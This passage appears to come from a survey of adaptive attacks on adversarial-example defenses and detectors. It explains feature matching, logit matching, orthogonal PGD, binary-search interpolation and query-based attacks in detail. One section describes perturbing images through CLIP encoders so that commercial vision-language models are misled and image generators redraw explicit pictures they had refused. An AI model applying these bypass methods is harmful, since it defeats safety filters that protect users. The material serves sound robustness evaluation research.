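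A defense can look for that disagreement. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds the training images with the most similar activations at each of several layers and checks whether their labels agree. A feature attack beat it on 70.0% of house-number images at a budget of 0.1, but on only 19.6% of MNIST digits at 0.3. Some of the successful changes altered what the image appeared to show. However, the attack tried only one guide per image, so these figures probably understate how often an attacker could succeed.

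### Choosing the layer and the guide

The natural layer to match is the last one that every check depends on. Against the generative classifier on CIFAR-10, this was the VGG layer that fed both the classifier and the detector. Matching an earlier layer covers more checks but is much harder. With a budget of 10/255, Sabour and colleagues reduced the distance to the guide's features to 12% of its starting value at a late layer, but only to 66% at an early one. Raising the budget to 25/255 still left 45% of the distance at the early layer.

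A layer's size only partly explains how hard it is to match, since the attack got closer at one layer with 64,896 numbers than at another with 43,264. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognize photographic styles, the attack often stalled at the late layer but worked easily on the logits. If a match stalls, a later layer is easy to try, provided that the defense doesn't check the earlier one.

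A random clean image is a reasonable first guide because a real input is known to produce its activations. The attack on *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* used the image from another class with the closest first-layer activations, since matching it should need a smaller change. The guide doesn't have to be an image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes matching any list of activations the attacker chooses, such as an average over a class. An average leaves out the quirks of individual images, but perhaps no real input produces it.

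Each extra guide requires another full run of the attack. One guide is enough if the match almost always succeeds. If it doesn't, the attacker can run a multi-targeted attack with several guides from each wrong class.

### The Odds are Odd: a test with noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that a match at a single point does not automatically defeat. They conjectured that attacks fit their changes too closely to one exact image, so that random noise partly undoes them and pushes the logits back towards the true class. For an input with predicted class y, the test works as follows:

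1. For every other class i, compute the lead of y, which is Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x).
2. Add random noise to the input many times and average the lead over the noisy copies.
3. Subtract the average from the original lead to get the drop caused by noise.
4. Standardize the drop, using its mean and spread on clean images for that pair of classes.
5. Reject the input if the drop for any class i exceeds a threshold set for that pair.

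On CIFAR-10, the test caught 99.1% of PGD examples and rejected 0.2% of clean images. Roth and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew about the test and ran PGD on the loss averaged over 100 noisy copies, which is EOT applied to the ordinary objective. The test still caught 71.4% of these examples and rejected 4.5% of clean images. They also tried differentiating through the test itself, but averaging worked better.

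Tramèr and colleagues worked out why these attacks failed by splitting the drop into two terms (before standardization):

drop = E[Zᵢ(x + noise) − Z_y(x + noise)] + (Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x))

The first term measures sensitivity to noise and is large if noise often changes the label. The second is the original lead, which is the network's confidence. An attack has to keep their sum small. The table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 3.

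| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 | Rejected |
| Carlini-Wagner, smallest change | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | 45 | 38 | 7 | Rejected |
| Logits matched to a clean image | 10 | 8 | 2 | Accepted |

PGD fails on confidence because it raises the lead as far as the budget allows. An attack that looks for the smallest change fails on sensitivity because it stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise sends the image back. Averaging PGD over noise raises the lead on noisy copies but leaves the lead without noise abnormally high. The test measures the difference between these two leads, and the averaged loss does not keep that difference small.

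The test also depends on the network being nonlinear. In a linear classifier, noise with mean zero leaves the average lead unchanged, so the drop would be zero for both clean and attacked images.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave the attacked image an ordinary level of confidence. They picked a clean image xₜ from another class and used PGD to minimize

‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖²

At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A more compute-intensive version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per input, caught only 10%. With ten tests, each has to be more lenient to keep the number of rejected clean images the same.

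Matching the logits at x′ controls the second term but only indirectly affects the first. Tramèr and colleagues then added the same matching objective averaged over noisy copies, so that those had ordinary logits too. The detector rejected none of the resulting images, although it rejects some clean ones. EOT helped once the attack applied it to the matching objective.

### An independent attack on the same detector

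Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had already broken the detector in nearly the same way. For each class, they averaged the logits of clean images and, separately, the logits of noisy copies. Their attack pulls the logits of x′ towards the first average and those of its noisy copies towards the second, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the share of attacks that the noise test caught on CIFAR-10 when it rejected 5% of clean images. Pixel values here range from −1 to 1.

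| Standard deviation of the noise | Margin loss | Margin loss averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The last row supports the explanation based on confidence. Noise that strong pushes about nine in ten pixel values to one end of the range, so the noisy copies retain almost nothing of the original image. The test then mostly measures the lead without noise, and averaging over noise hardly helps the attacker.

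Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize attacks from the same logits. Trained on ordinary attacks, it caught at most 1.6% of the matched images. After retraining on matched images, it caught 62.7%, perhaps because they were all matched to the same class averages and so looked too typical. Adding the detector's loss to the attack cut the detection rate to 1.7%. Another 25 rounds of retraining against the improved attack raised it only to 2.9%.

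### Why robust networks resist matching

These attacks assume that a small change to the image can move its features a long way, which is usually not true of an adversarially trained network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) matched features at the second-to-last layer of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using ImageNet photographs. With the ordinary network, they could get close to the guide's features while the image still looked like the original. With the adversarially trained network, they couldn't get close until they allowed a much larger change than the one used in training, and with no limit the attacked image came to look like the guide.

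Tramèr and colleagues therefore expect logit matching to fail if someone runs the noise test on a robust classifier. They leave open how well that combination would resist attacks, and suggest putting the confidence term directly into the loss.

The attack can also fail on an ordinary network if the budget is too small. On some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

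Failing to match the guide's features is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker only needs a wrong answer that the defense accepts. Far from the guide, the squared distance is also an inconsistent loss, because a smaller distance doesn't always mean a better attack. Suppose the guide's logits are (0, 10, 0) and the first class is the true one. An image with logits (6, 5, 0) has a squared distance of 61 and is still classified correctly, while one with logits (4, 5, 8) has a squared distance of 105 and is misclassified. Against a robust classifier with no detector, the margin loss is the better choice.

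Hidden layers can still help an attacker there. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reports that networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method remain highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden activations. An attacker can change only the pixels, but the paper's Latent Attack exploits this weakness through them and performed about as well as PGD. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) also finds hidden features of some "robust" models surprisingly easy to attack, and uses them in the gradient steps of an ℓ∞ attack. It concludes that robustness may depend on how well an attacker uses the defender's hidden components. These results are consistent with those of Engstrom and colleagues, because hidden features can shift towards a wrong label even when the perturbation budget is too small to make them match another image's.

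### Matching the output of public image encoders

Many current systems pass an image through an encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and give that to a language model. Whatever the language model does with the picture depends on the embedding, so the encoder's output is an obvious place to match. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps of PGD at 8/255 to maximize

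Σ similarity(f(x′), f(target)), summed over several public CLIP encoders f

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The search alters the image at random to help the result transfer to commercial models. CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so the target can be a phrase. When the target for eight photographs of historical events was "fake news", the share of answers that called the event fake ranged from 37.5% to 100% across six commercial models.

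Getting a model to name the person in the guide image was harder than stopping it from naming the person in the original. Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs of each of ten public figures towards each of the others, giving 90 pairs. Four models failed to name the original person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person in the guide in only 22% to 54%. Success varied considerably with whether the two people shared attributes such as gender and race.

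The choice of guide also mattered in a test on three image generators that had refused to redraw a set of explicit pictures. The generators accepted 94% to 100% of the requests after the attack matched the pictures to dolls, and 70% to 92% after it matched them to teddy bears. Pictures with prominent text were harder to disguise, probably because the models read the text, and for some of these Zhang and colleagues raised the budget to 32/255.

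Sabour and colleagues had seen much weaker transfer between single networks. Other networks misclassified 54% of their images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. Using several encoders and random alterations probably explains part of the improvement, though the models and tasks also differ. These commercial systems came with no claim that they resist changes of a stated size, so the results show how far a feature attack can transfer but don't refute a published defense.

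## Fooling a classifier and a detector at once

Feature matching can fail if the detector uses information beyond the matched features, or if the network's features are hard to match. The attacker then has to find an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Below, D(x) is the detector's score for an input x, and the detector rejects x when D(x) is positive.

PGD can usually reach either goal alone. Combining them is harder because a step towards one often undoes progress towards the other.

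### Rejection as an extra class

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner turned a classifier and its detector into a single classifier so they could use their existing attack. Grosse and colleagues' detector already had this form, because they had retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. The attack therefore only had to aim at one of the ordinary classes. On MNIST it always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

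Gong and colleagues used a separate network as the detector. Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier by adding one more class with the logit

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

Suppose the ordinary logits are 2, 5 and 3. If D(x) is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins, which means the input is rejected. If D(x) is −0.4, the extra class gets 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the second class wins. An attack that makes an ordinary wrong class win has therefore fooled both networks. This attack always succeeded on MNIST, with an average change of 2.31, and on CIFAR-10 the detector increased the necessary change by less than 5%. An attack using the same formula also fooled a detector by Metzen and colleagues that reads the classifier's hidden layers. Against that detector, the average change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227 and stayed invisible.

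Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is mostly linear, so a single weight c suits the whole search. But it works only if the largest logit is positive. If the largest logit is −2 and D(x) is 0.4, the extra class gets −2.8, which is below −2, so the combined classifier accepts an input that the real detector rejects. Adding the score to the largest logit instead, maxᵢ Zᵢ(x) + D(x), avoids this problem. Then, once the target class leads the ordinary classes, the margin loss is the larger of D(x) and the best rival's logit minus the target's. Gradient descent therefore works on whichever condition is further from being met.

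Two detectors by Feinman and colleagues needed other losses. Kernel density estimation compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and rejects the image if too few are close. On CIFAR-10 this fails even against an unadapted attack, because 80% of adversarial examples have a higher density than the originals. For MNIST, Carlini and Wagner added a term to the loss:

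max(−log K(x′) − m, 0)

Here K is the density and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The term reaches zero once the image is at least as typical as half the training set. The attack ran in two phases, which allowed a different weight c in each. It first found an ordinary adversarial example, then started from that image and minimized the loss with the new term. The average change rose to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

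The other detector runs the network 30 times, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects the image if U(x), the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, is too high. Carlini and Wagner's first loss put U(x), minus the rejection threshold, into the extra-class formula. It mostly failed because U(x) comes from probabilities, not logits, so they dropped U(x) from the loss. Instead, they made several fixed copies of the network, each with different random neurons switched off, and minimized the sum of the copies' margin losses. If every copy gives the target class a high probability, the probabilities hardly vary and the detector accepts the image.

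The copies must give similar probabilities as well as the same label. With two classes, if two copies assign the target class probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0, U(x) is 0.08, four times the threshold of 0.02 that detected simpler attacks on MNIST. The attacker can reduce this disagreement by raising κ, the lead that the margin loss requires for the target class. The new attack needed an average change of 3.68 on MNIST.

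### Why weighted sums fail

The usual way to attack a detector is simpler. The attacker adds its score to the classifier's loss L and minimizes

L(x′) + λ · D(x′)

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses often fails. Suppose the attacker controls one number d between −1 and 1. The classifier errs when d is at least 0.3, and the detector accepts the input when d is at most 0.6, so the attack succeeds for any d from 0.3 to 0.6. The weighted sum is (0.3 − d) + λ(d − 0.6), which equals a constant plus (λ − 1)d.

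| Weight | Where descent ends | Classifier | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | d = 1 | Wrong | Rejects |
| λ exactly 1 | Wherever it started | Depends on the start | Depends on the start |
| λ above 1 | d = −1 | Correct | Accepts |

No value of the weight λ makes the attack succeed, although almost a sixth of the range would fool both the classifier and the detector. With λ below 1, the attack moves the input 0.7 further than it needs to fool the classifier, and this extra movement makes the detector reject the input. Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for an attack that overshoots one condition while the other remains unmet.

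Clipping each term at zero solves the toy problem. The loss max(0.3 − d, 0) + λ · max(d − 0.6, 0) is zero exactly when d lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and descent with small steps reaches that range for any positive λ. Carlini and Wagner also clipped the term they used against kernel density.

On a real network, clipping stops the overshoot, but the attacker still has to choose a weight because the term with the larger gradient dominates the step while both conditions are unmet. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the weight has to suit both the start and the end of the search, and in the worst case no fixed weight does. Attackers using PGD don't need to tune a weight for the size of the change, because they can clip an image back into the budget. There is no comparably easy way to move an image back into the set that a detector accepts.

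Recent detector papers still use plain sums. The adaptive attack in *USAD* (2026) maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with no weight or clip. If the loss is cross-entropy, which is unbounded, the attack can keep increasing this objective by making the classifier more confident in its mistake while the detector still rejects the image. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) varies the weight. With λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, its detector alone kept 20.7% to 23.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% of clean images rejected. The weight seems to have mattered little within that range, but all three runs could have wasted perturbation in the same way. The paper also checks for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack, but that attack uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can't reveal masking in the detector.

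Adding the two losses can work well if the goals don't conflict, as with the speech-recognition detector among the thirteen defenses from 2020. This detector transcribes a whole recording and then only its opening, and rejects the recording if the second transcript doesn't match the start of the first. Tramèr and colleagues added two losses with equal weight, one pushing the full transcript towards a target sentence and the other pushing the opening's transcript towards the start of that sentence. They didn't push the opening towards the current full transcript, because that transcript keeps changing during the attack and would have made the two losses conflict.

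The hardest version of the detector cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. The attack targeted cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% at once, which also worked for the points in between. The median change to the recording rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues avoid the sum by working on one goal at a time. Before each step, their selective attack checks whether the classifier returns the target class. If not, the step follows the classifier's gradient and ignores the detector. If so, the step follows the detector's gradient. The attack needs no weight, and it doesn't matter if one gradient is a thousand times larger. The staged loss against asymmetrical adversarial training works in much the same way.

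In the one-number example, an attack that starts at 0 with steps of 0.05 climbs to 0.3, where the classifier makes a mistake. The formula in the paper then keeps lowering the detector's score even though the detector already accepts the input, so d repeatedly drops below 0.3 and climbs back. The attacker therefore has to save any image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Large steps can miss the target range between 0.3 and 0.6. With steps of 0.6, for example, an attack that reaches 0.8 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8.

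This back-and-forth is a real problem for selective steps, because the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions. The orthogonal attack removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Let u be the gradient of the classifier's loss and v the gradient of the detector's score. The attack moves against one of these directions:

- If the classifier isn't fooled yet: u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) v
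- If it is: v − (u · v / ‖u‖²) u

The first direction is perpendicular to v, so a small step along it lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. A small step along the second lowers the detector's score and leaves the classifier's loss almost unchanged. For example, if u = (−2, −1) and v = (1, 0), changing the first input helps against the classifier but raises the detector's score. The formula gives (0, −1) for the first direction, so the attack changes only the second input. The projections printed in the paper seem to have their subscripts swapped, which would give a step parallel to the gradient it starts from, but the surrounding text describes the perpendicular version.

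An orthogonal step gets shorter as the conflict between the goals grows. If the cosine of the angle between u and v is −0.9, the step keeps 44% of its length, and at −0.99 it keeps 14%. In the one-number example the gradients lie on the same line, so the step is zero and the attack can't move, although selective steps succeed. Taking the sign of each entry, as PGD usually does under an ℓ∞ budget, also makes the step no longer orthogonal. The vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), but its sign vector, (1, −1), is not.

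Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- **Honeypots** (Shan and colleagues, 2020) plant patterns in the network during training that are easy for an attack to find. The detector rejects inputs whose activations resemble those that the patterns cause.
- **Dense Layer Analysis** (DLA, Sperl and colleagues, 2020) trains a second network to recognize attacks from the classifier's activations.
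- **The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector** (SID, Tian and colleagues, 2021) compares the classifier with a twin that first applies a wavelet transform to the image, and rejects inputs on which the two disagree.
- **The steganalysis detector** (Liu and colleagues, 2019) looks for unusual differences between neighboring pixels, as programs that search for hidden messages do.

The table shows how often targeted attacks succeeded when each detector rejected 5% of clean images. The first three detectors protect CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the last protects an ImageNet classifier.

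| Detector | Original result, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.01 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.01 | Selective, ε = 0.031 | Orthogonal, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% | 100% | 100% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 100% |

Neither attack is always better, so an attacker should run both and keep the better result for each image. On DLA at the smaller budget, for example, orthogonal steps succeeded less than half as often as selective ones.

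Even with each detector set to reject half of all clean images, the better attack succeeded 62% to 98% of the time at the larger budget. For the honeypots, the paper's table gives 92%, but its text gives more than 99.9%. The honeypot and DLA designers confirmed that the adversarial images got past their detectors.

The steganalysis result is less direct. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector, replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, and attacked only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. They show that those statistics don't reliably reveal an attack, which falls somewhat short of breaking the published system. They also warn against using their attack on new defenses without understanding the problem it was designed to fix.

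### A search in place of a loss

Some detectors are hard to express as a loss at all. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, proposed one that attacks every input it receives. It rests on two properties of natural images. Random noise rarely changes their label, yet a gradient attack can change it within a few steps. The detector therefore applies two tests:

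1. Add random noise to the input and measure how much the class probabilities change. Reject the input if they change too much.
2. Run a gradient attack on the input and count the steps until the label changes, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other. Reject the input if either count is too high.

An image just across the decision boundary fails the noise test, as it does with the detector by Roth and colleagues. An attacker can push the image deeper into the wrong class, but then the second test needs more steps. Yu and colleagues call the two criteria "mutually exclusive" for an attacker.

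Their own adaptive attack minimized λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄. L₁ pushes the image towards the target class, and L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise. The last two terms stand in for the step counts, which have no gradient. L₃ is low when one gradient step towards a random other class reaches that class, and L₄ is low when one step away from the target class leaves it. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one on CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 49% of the attacks on ImageNet while rejecting 20% of clean images. The table shows how the attack's learning rate affected each test when L₁ used cross-entropy.

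| Learning rate | Caught by the noise test | Caught by the targeted step count | Caught by the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

The combined detector can catch fewer adversarial images than one of its tests alone, because each test has to be more lenient for the tests together to flag only 20% of clean images. Yu and colleagues read these results as a fundamental trade-off, but the numbers would be the same if good adversarial images existed and the four-term loss couldn't find them. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could minimize all four terms together and suspected that L₁ would dominate. Yu and colleagues had set λ to 2 or 3 to make L₁ dominate.

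In this evaluation, PGD without signs did far better with the margin loss than with cross-entropy. The detector's code also leaves out the signs when it counts steps, which is another reason for doubt. The steps are tiny when the network is very confident, so the count depends on the size of the gradient as well as on the distance to the boundary. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the signs out on purpose, but Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the signs.

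Tramèr and colleagues could have matched the features of a clean image, but they chose to build the required image directly. They ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD with signs to get a confidently misclassified image x′, then looked along the straight line between it and the clean image x:

x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

Setting α = 0 gives the clean image, and α = 1 gives the confident adversarial one. Some value in between may give an image far enough past the decision boundary to withstand noise but close enough to it to pass the step-count test. Every image between the two stays within the perturbation budget, so the attacker only has to search for α.

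Their first version tried 1,000 values of α. This took several minutes per image, because each trial runs the detector's own attack, and it missed cases where the only workable α was below 0.0001. Binary search is faster and finer, since 20 halvings narrow α down to about a millionth. The direction of each move follows from what α does:

| Image at the current α | What it means | Next move |
|---|---|---|
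| Correct label | It hasn't crossed the boundary | Raise α |
| Wrong label, fails only the noise test | It is too close to the boundary | Raise α |
| Wrong label, fails only the step count | It is too deep in the wrong class | Lower α |
| Wrong label, passes both | The attack has succeeded | Stop |
| Wrong label, fails both | This line is unlikely to help | Make a new x′ |

The paper reverses the two moves for an image that fails a single test, so following it would push an image that is too deep even deeper. It also omits the check for a correct label, which the search needs because a clean image passes both tests. If the workable values run from 0.42 to 0.45, the search tries 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.4375, which succeeds.

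This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. An adversarial image can therefore satisfy both criteria at a budget of 0.1. Yu and colleagues describe that budget as very strong and often visible, so the result doesn't show how well the detector works at smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that BPDA, which the original attack had used for L₃ and L₄, is a poor fit for a count of attack steps because it suits functions that are almost differentiable.

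### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Adversarial training can also harden a detector. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this with RADAR, which trains the detector on images built with orthogonal steps to fool both the detector and the classifier. The classifier doesn't change. Before this training, selective and orthogonal attacks at 16/255 succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average across three datasets, with the detector rejecting 5% of clean images. Afterwards, they succeeded 0% to 2% of the time.

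These figures are hard to accept as they stand. Detection generally improved as the budget grew, and attacks at some smaller budgets succeeded as much as 17% of the time. This is one of the 2018 symptoms of gradient masking, and it means the attacks at 16/255 must have missed adversarial images that exist. Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss now levels off after a few steps at a much higher value than before. They see this as a sign of robustness, but masking can produce the same pattern. Their attack took 100 steps of size 0.03, each nearly half the budget, which may be too coarse for a finely balanced search. They trained the detector on one of three attacks (plain PGD, selective and orthogonal) and tested it on all three.

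The same paper ranks RADAR far above the honeypot, DLA and SID defenses. Its "robust accuracy" for those three is exactly 100% minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues had published for targeted attacks, so the comparison mixes results from different attacks and settings.

There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector works for all changes up to ε. Then you can classify an image changed by up to ε/2 by searching every point within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returning the classifier's label for that point. The clean image is among the points searched, so the search will succeed if the detector accepts the clean image. Every point searched is within ε of the clean image, so the classifier's label is correct for any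 point the detector accepts.

Nobody could run this search in practice, but it shows how much a detector's claim implies. On CIFAR-10, RADAR's classifiers are about 93% accurate. Subtracting 5% for rejected clean images and 2% for successful attacks leaves about 86%, so RADAR's results at 16/255 would imply a classifier with at least 86% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28%. A weak attack is the more likely explanation for the gap, though a very slow classifier might be that much better. Nobody seems to have published an independent re-test.

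Later results for a similar idea are much more modest. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, to recover the true label of attacked images. The detector accepts the classifier's answer only if the verifier gives that class enough probability. In direct attacks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 57% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Four detectors without adversarial training, attacked in the same way, let through 98% to 100%. The adversarial training clearly helps against these attacks, since removing it from the verifier in a separate ablation raised the share that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%.

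Under an ℓ2 attack with a limit of 3.0, 96% of the images got through on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a limitation across types of perturbation, but the budgets also differ in size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the ℓ2 limit allowed a much larger change. On STL-10, whose images are normally 96 pixels wide, the same ℓ∞ change has an ℓ2 length of 5.2. There the ℓ2 limit allowed a smaller change, and 38% of the images got through, compared with 51% under the ℓ∞ attack.

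The 57% probably underestimates the attacker's success. Three ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same figure, but all three are closely related to PGD. Each image also had only one target class, whereas a real attacker could try all nine wrong classes. The attack used in training is also weak because it pushes the verifier away from the true class but not towards the target. It can use up its perturbation budget making the verifier choose a third class, in which case the detector would still reject the image.

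## Attacks that need no gradients

Almost every attack so far uses a gradient from the defense or from a stand-in for part of it. When neither gives a useful direction, an attacker can still run the defense on many altered inputs and compare the results. Score-based attacks use the class scores, and decision-based attacks use only the final label. Both treat the whole defense as one function, including any rounding, preprocessing or detector, so no part of it has to be differentiable, but they need many queries, meaning runs of the model on inputs the attacker chooses.

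### When to give up the model's own gradient

A gradient describes how the loss changes over an infinitesimal distance, but an attack moves much further. In the one-pixel example from the discussion of BPDA, where p(x) rounds x to the nearest quarter and the score is 0.9 − 2p(x), the gradient at x = 0.35 is zero. Comparing the scores at 0.34 and 0.36 also gives a slope of zero, because both values round to 0.25. But the scores at 0.25 and 0.45 are 0.4 and −0.1, which gives a slope of −2.5, close to the average slope of −2 over the whole range.

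Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example, an undefended network that rounds its logits extremely finely. Its gradients are zero or undefined, but an attacker can still estimate the slope from differences between scores. An attacker with the code could also just delete the rounding. Attacking without the model's gradient makes more sense when the part that breaks the gradient runs through the whole network and has no obvious substitute.

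### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct method is finite differences. For each pixel value i, the attacker raises it by h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference in the loss f by the distance:

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries and 100 steps cost 614,400. For an ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide, a single gradient costs about 301,000. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used finite differences for both single-step and iterative attacks, and cut the cost by estimating one slope for a group of pixels. The method fails if h is too small to cross a flat stretch, or so large that the two points have little to do with each other.

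Another approach changes all the pixels at once in random directions. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned an older optimization method of this kind, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), into an attack:

1. Draw n random vectors vᵢ, with every entry either +1 or −1.
2. For each vector, query the model at x + δvᵢ and x − δvᵢ.
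3. Estimate the gradient as g = (1/n) Σ [f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)] / (2δ) · vᵢ
4. Take a step along g that improves the loss, project back to the budget, and repeat.

In the toy model with score 2a − 3b + 0.5, the slope is −1 along the direction (1, 1) and 5 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (−1, −1) and (5, −5), which average to (2, −3), the exact gradient. NES (natural evolution strategies) works the same way but draws the directions from a normal distribution. Uesato and colleagues tried several such methods and thought the choice among them mattered little.

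With thousands of pixels, each pixel's estimate also picks up noise from all the others. If the loss is linear and all the gradient entries on a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, an estimate from n directions has the right sign for a given pixel with probability Φ(√(n / 3,071)), where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Directions | Queries | Chance of the right sign |
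|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 57% |
| 3,072 | 6,144 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 96% |

Finite differences would get every sign of the gradient right using 6,144 queries. Random directions are useful because the attacker can stop much earlier. A signed step with 57% of the signs right makes about 14% as much progress as one with every sign right, and uses 3% as many queries.

The size of δ also sets the scale at which the attack measures the loss. With normally distributed directions, the estimate equals, on average, the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss over the surrounding points. This averaging removes small jumps and flat stretches but keeps slopes that extend over longer distances.

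Uesato and colleagues re-tested published defenses with PGD where gradients were useful and SPSA where they weren't, so PGD may have caused some of the drops in this table.

| Defense | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Original evaluation | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Non-differentiable input transformations | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
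| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% |

Athalye and colleagues had reduced PixelDefend to 9% with BPDA at the same budget, so two groups working separately reached much the same figure.

One of the 2018 symptoms of gradient masking is that a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack, and Carlini and colleagues consider checking for this the most important reason to run a gradient-free attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that an adversarially trained network passed this check. SPSA with a batch size of 8,192 and 40 steps left the network at 64.9% accuracy, while PGD left it at 61.1%. The two attacks also reached similar losses on individual images. If the batch size counts directions, the SPSA test took about 655,000 queries per image.

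### Random search

Random search tries a random change, queries the model once, and keeps the change if the loss improves, so it never estimates a gradient. The best-known version is Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020). Under an ℓ∞ budget, it starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε and −ε to the image. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to +ε or −ε for each color channel, and keeps the new square only if the margin loss improves. The squares shrink as the search continues.

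Gradient-free attacks can succeed with very few queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) reports that Square Attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99.4% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Successful attacks took 112 queries on average, less than 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences.

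Square Attack needs scores only to decide which of two images is better, so a defense that stretches or squeezes the scores without changing which image ranks higher has no effect on it. The search fails when the scores rank candidates in the wrong order, or when improving the loss takes several changes together rather than a single square.

### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

If the model returns only a label, the loss is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, so the attacker has to search there. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack of 2018 starts from an image the model already misclassifies. At each step, the attack moves a little in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the clean image, then moves slightly closer to the clean image. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new point. It adjusts the size of both moves according to how often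 they succeed.

Like the Boundary Attack, the Brendel-Bethge attack on the ensemble moves along the decision boundary, but it uses gradients to choose its direction. Without gradients, most of the Boundary Attack's proposed steps fail and each query provides very little information. Carlini and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack often finds changes about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

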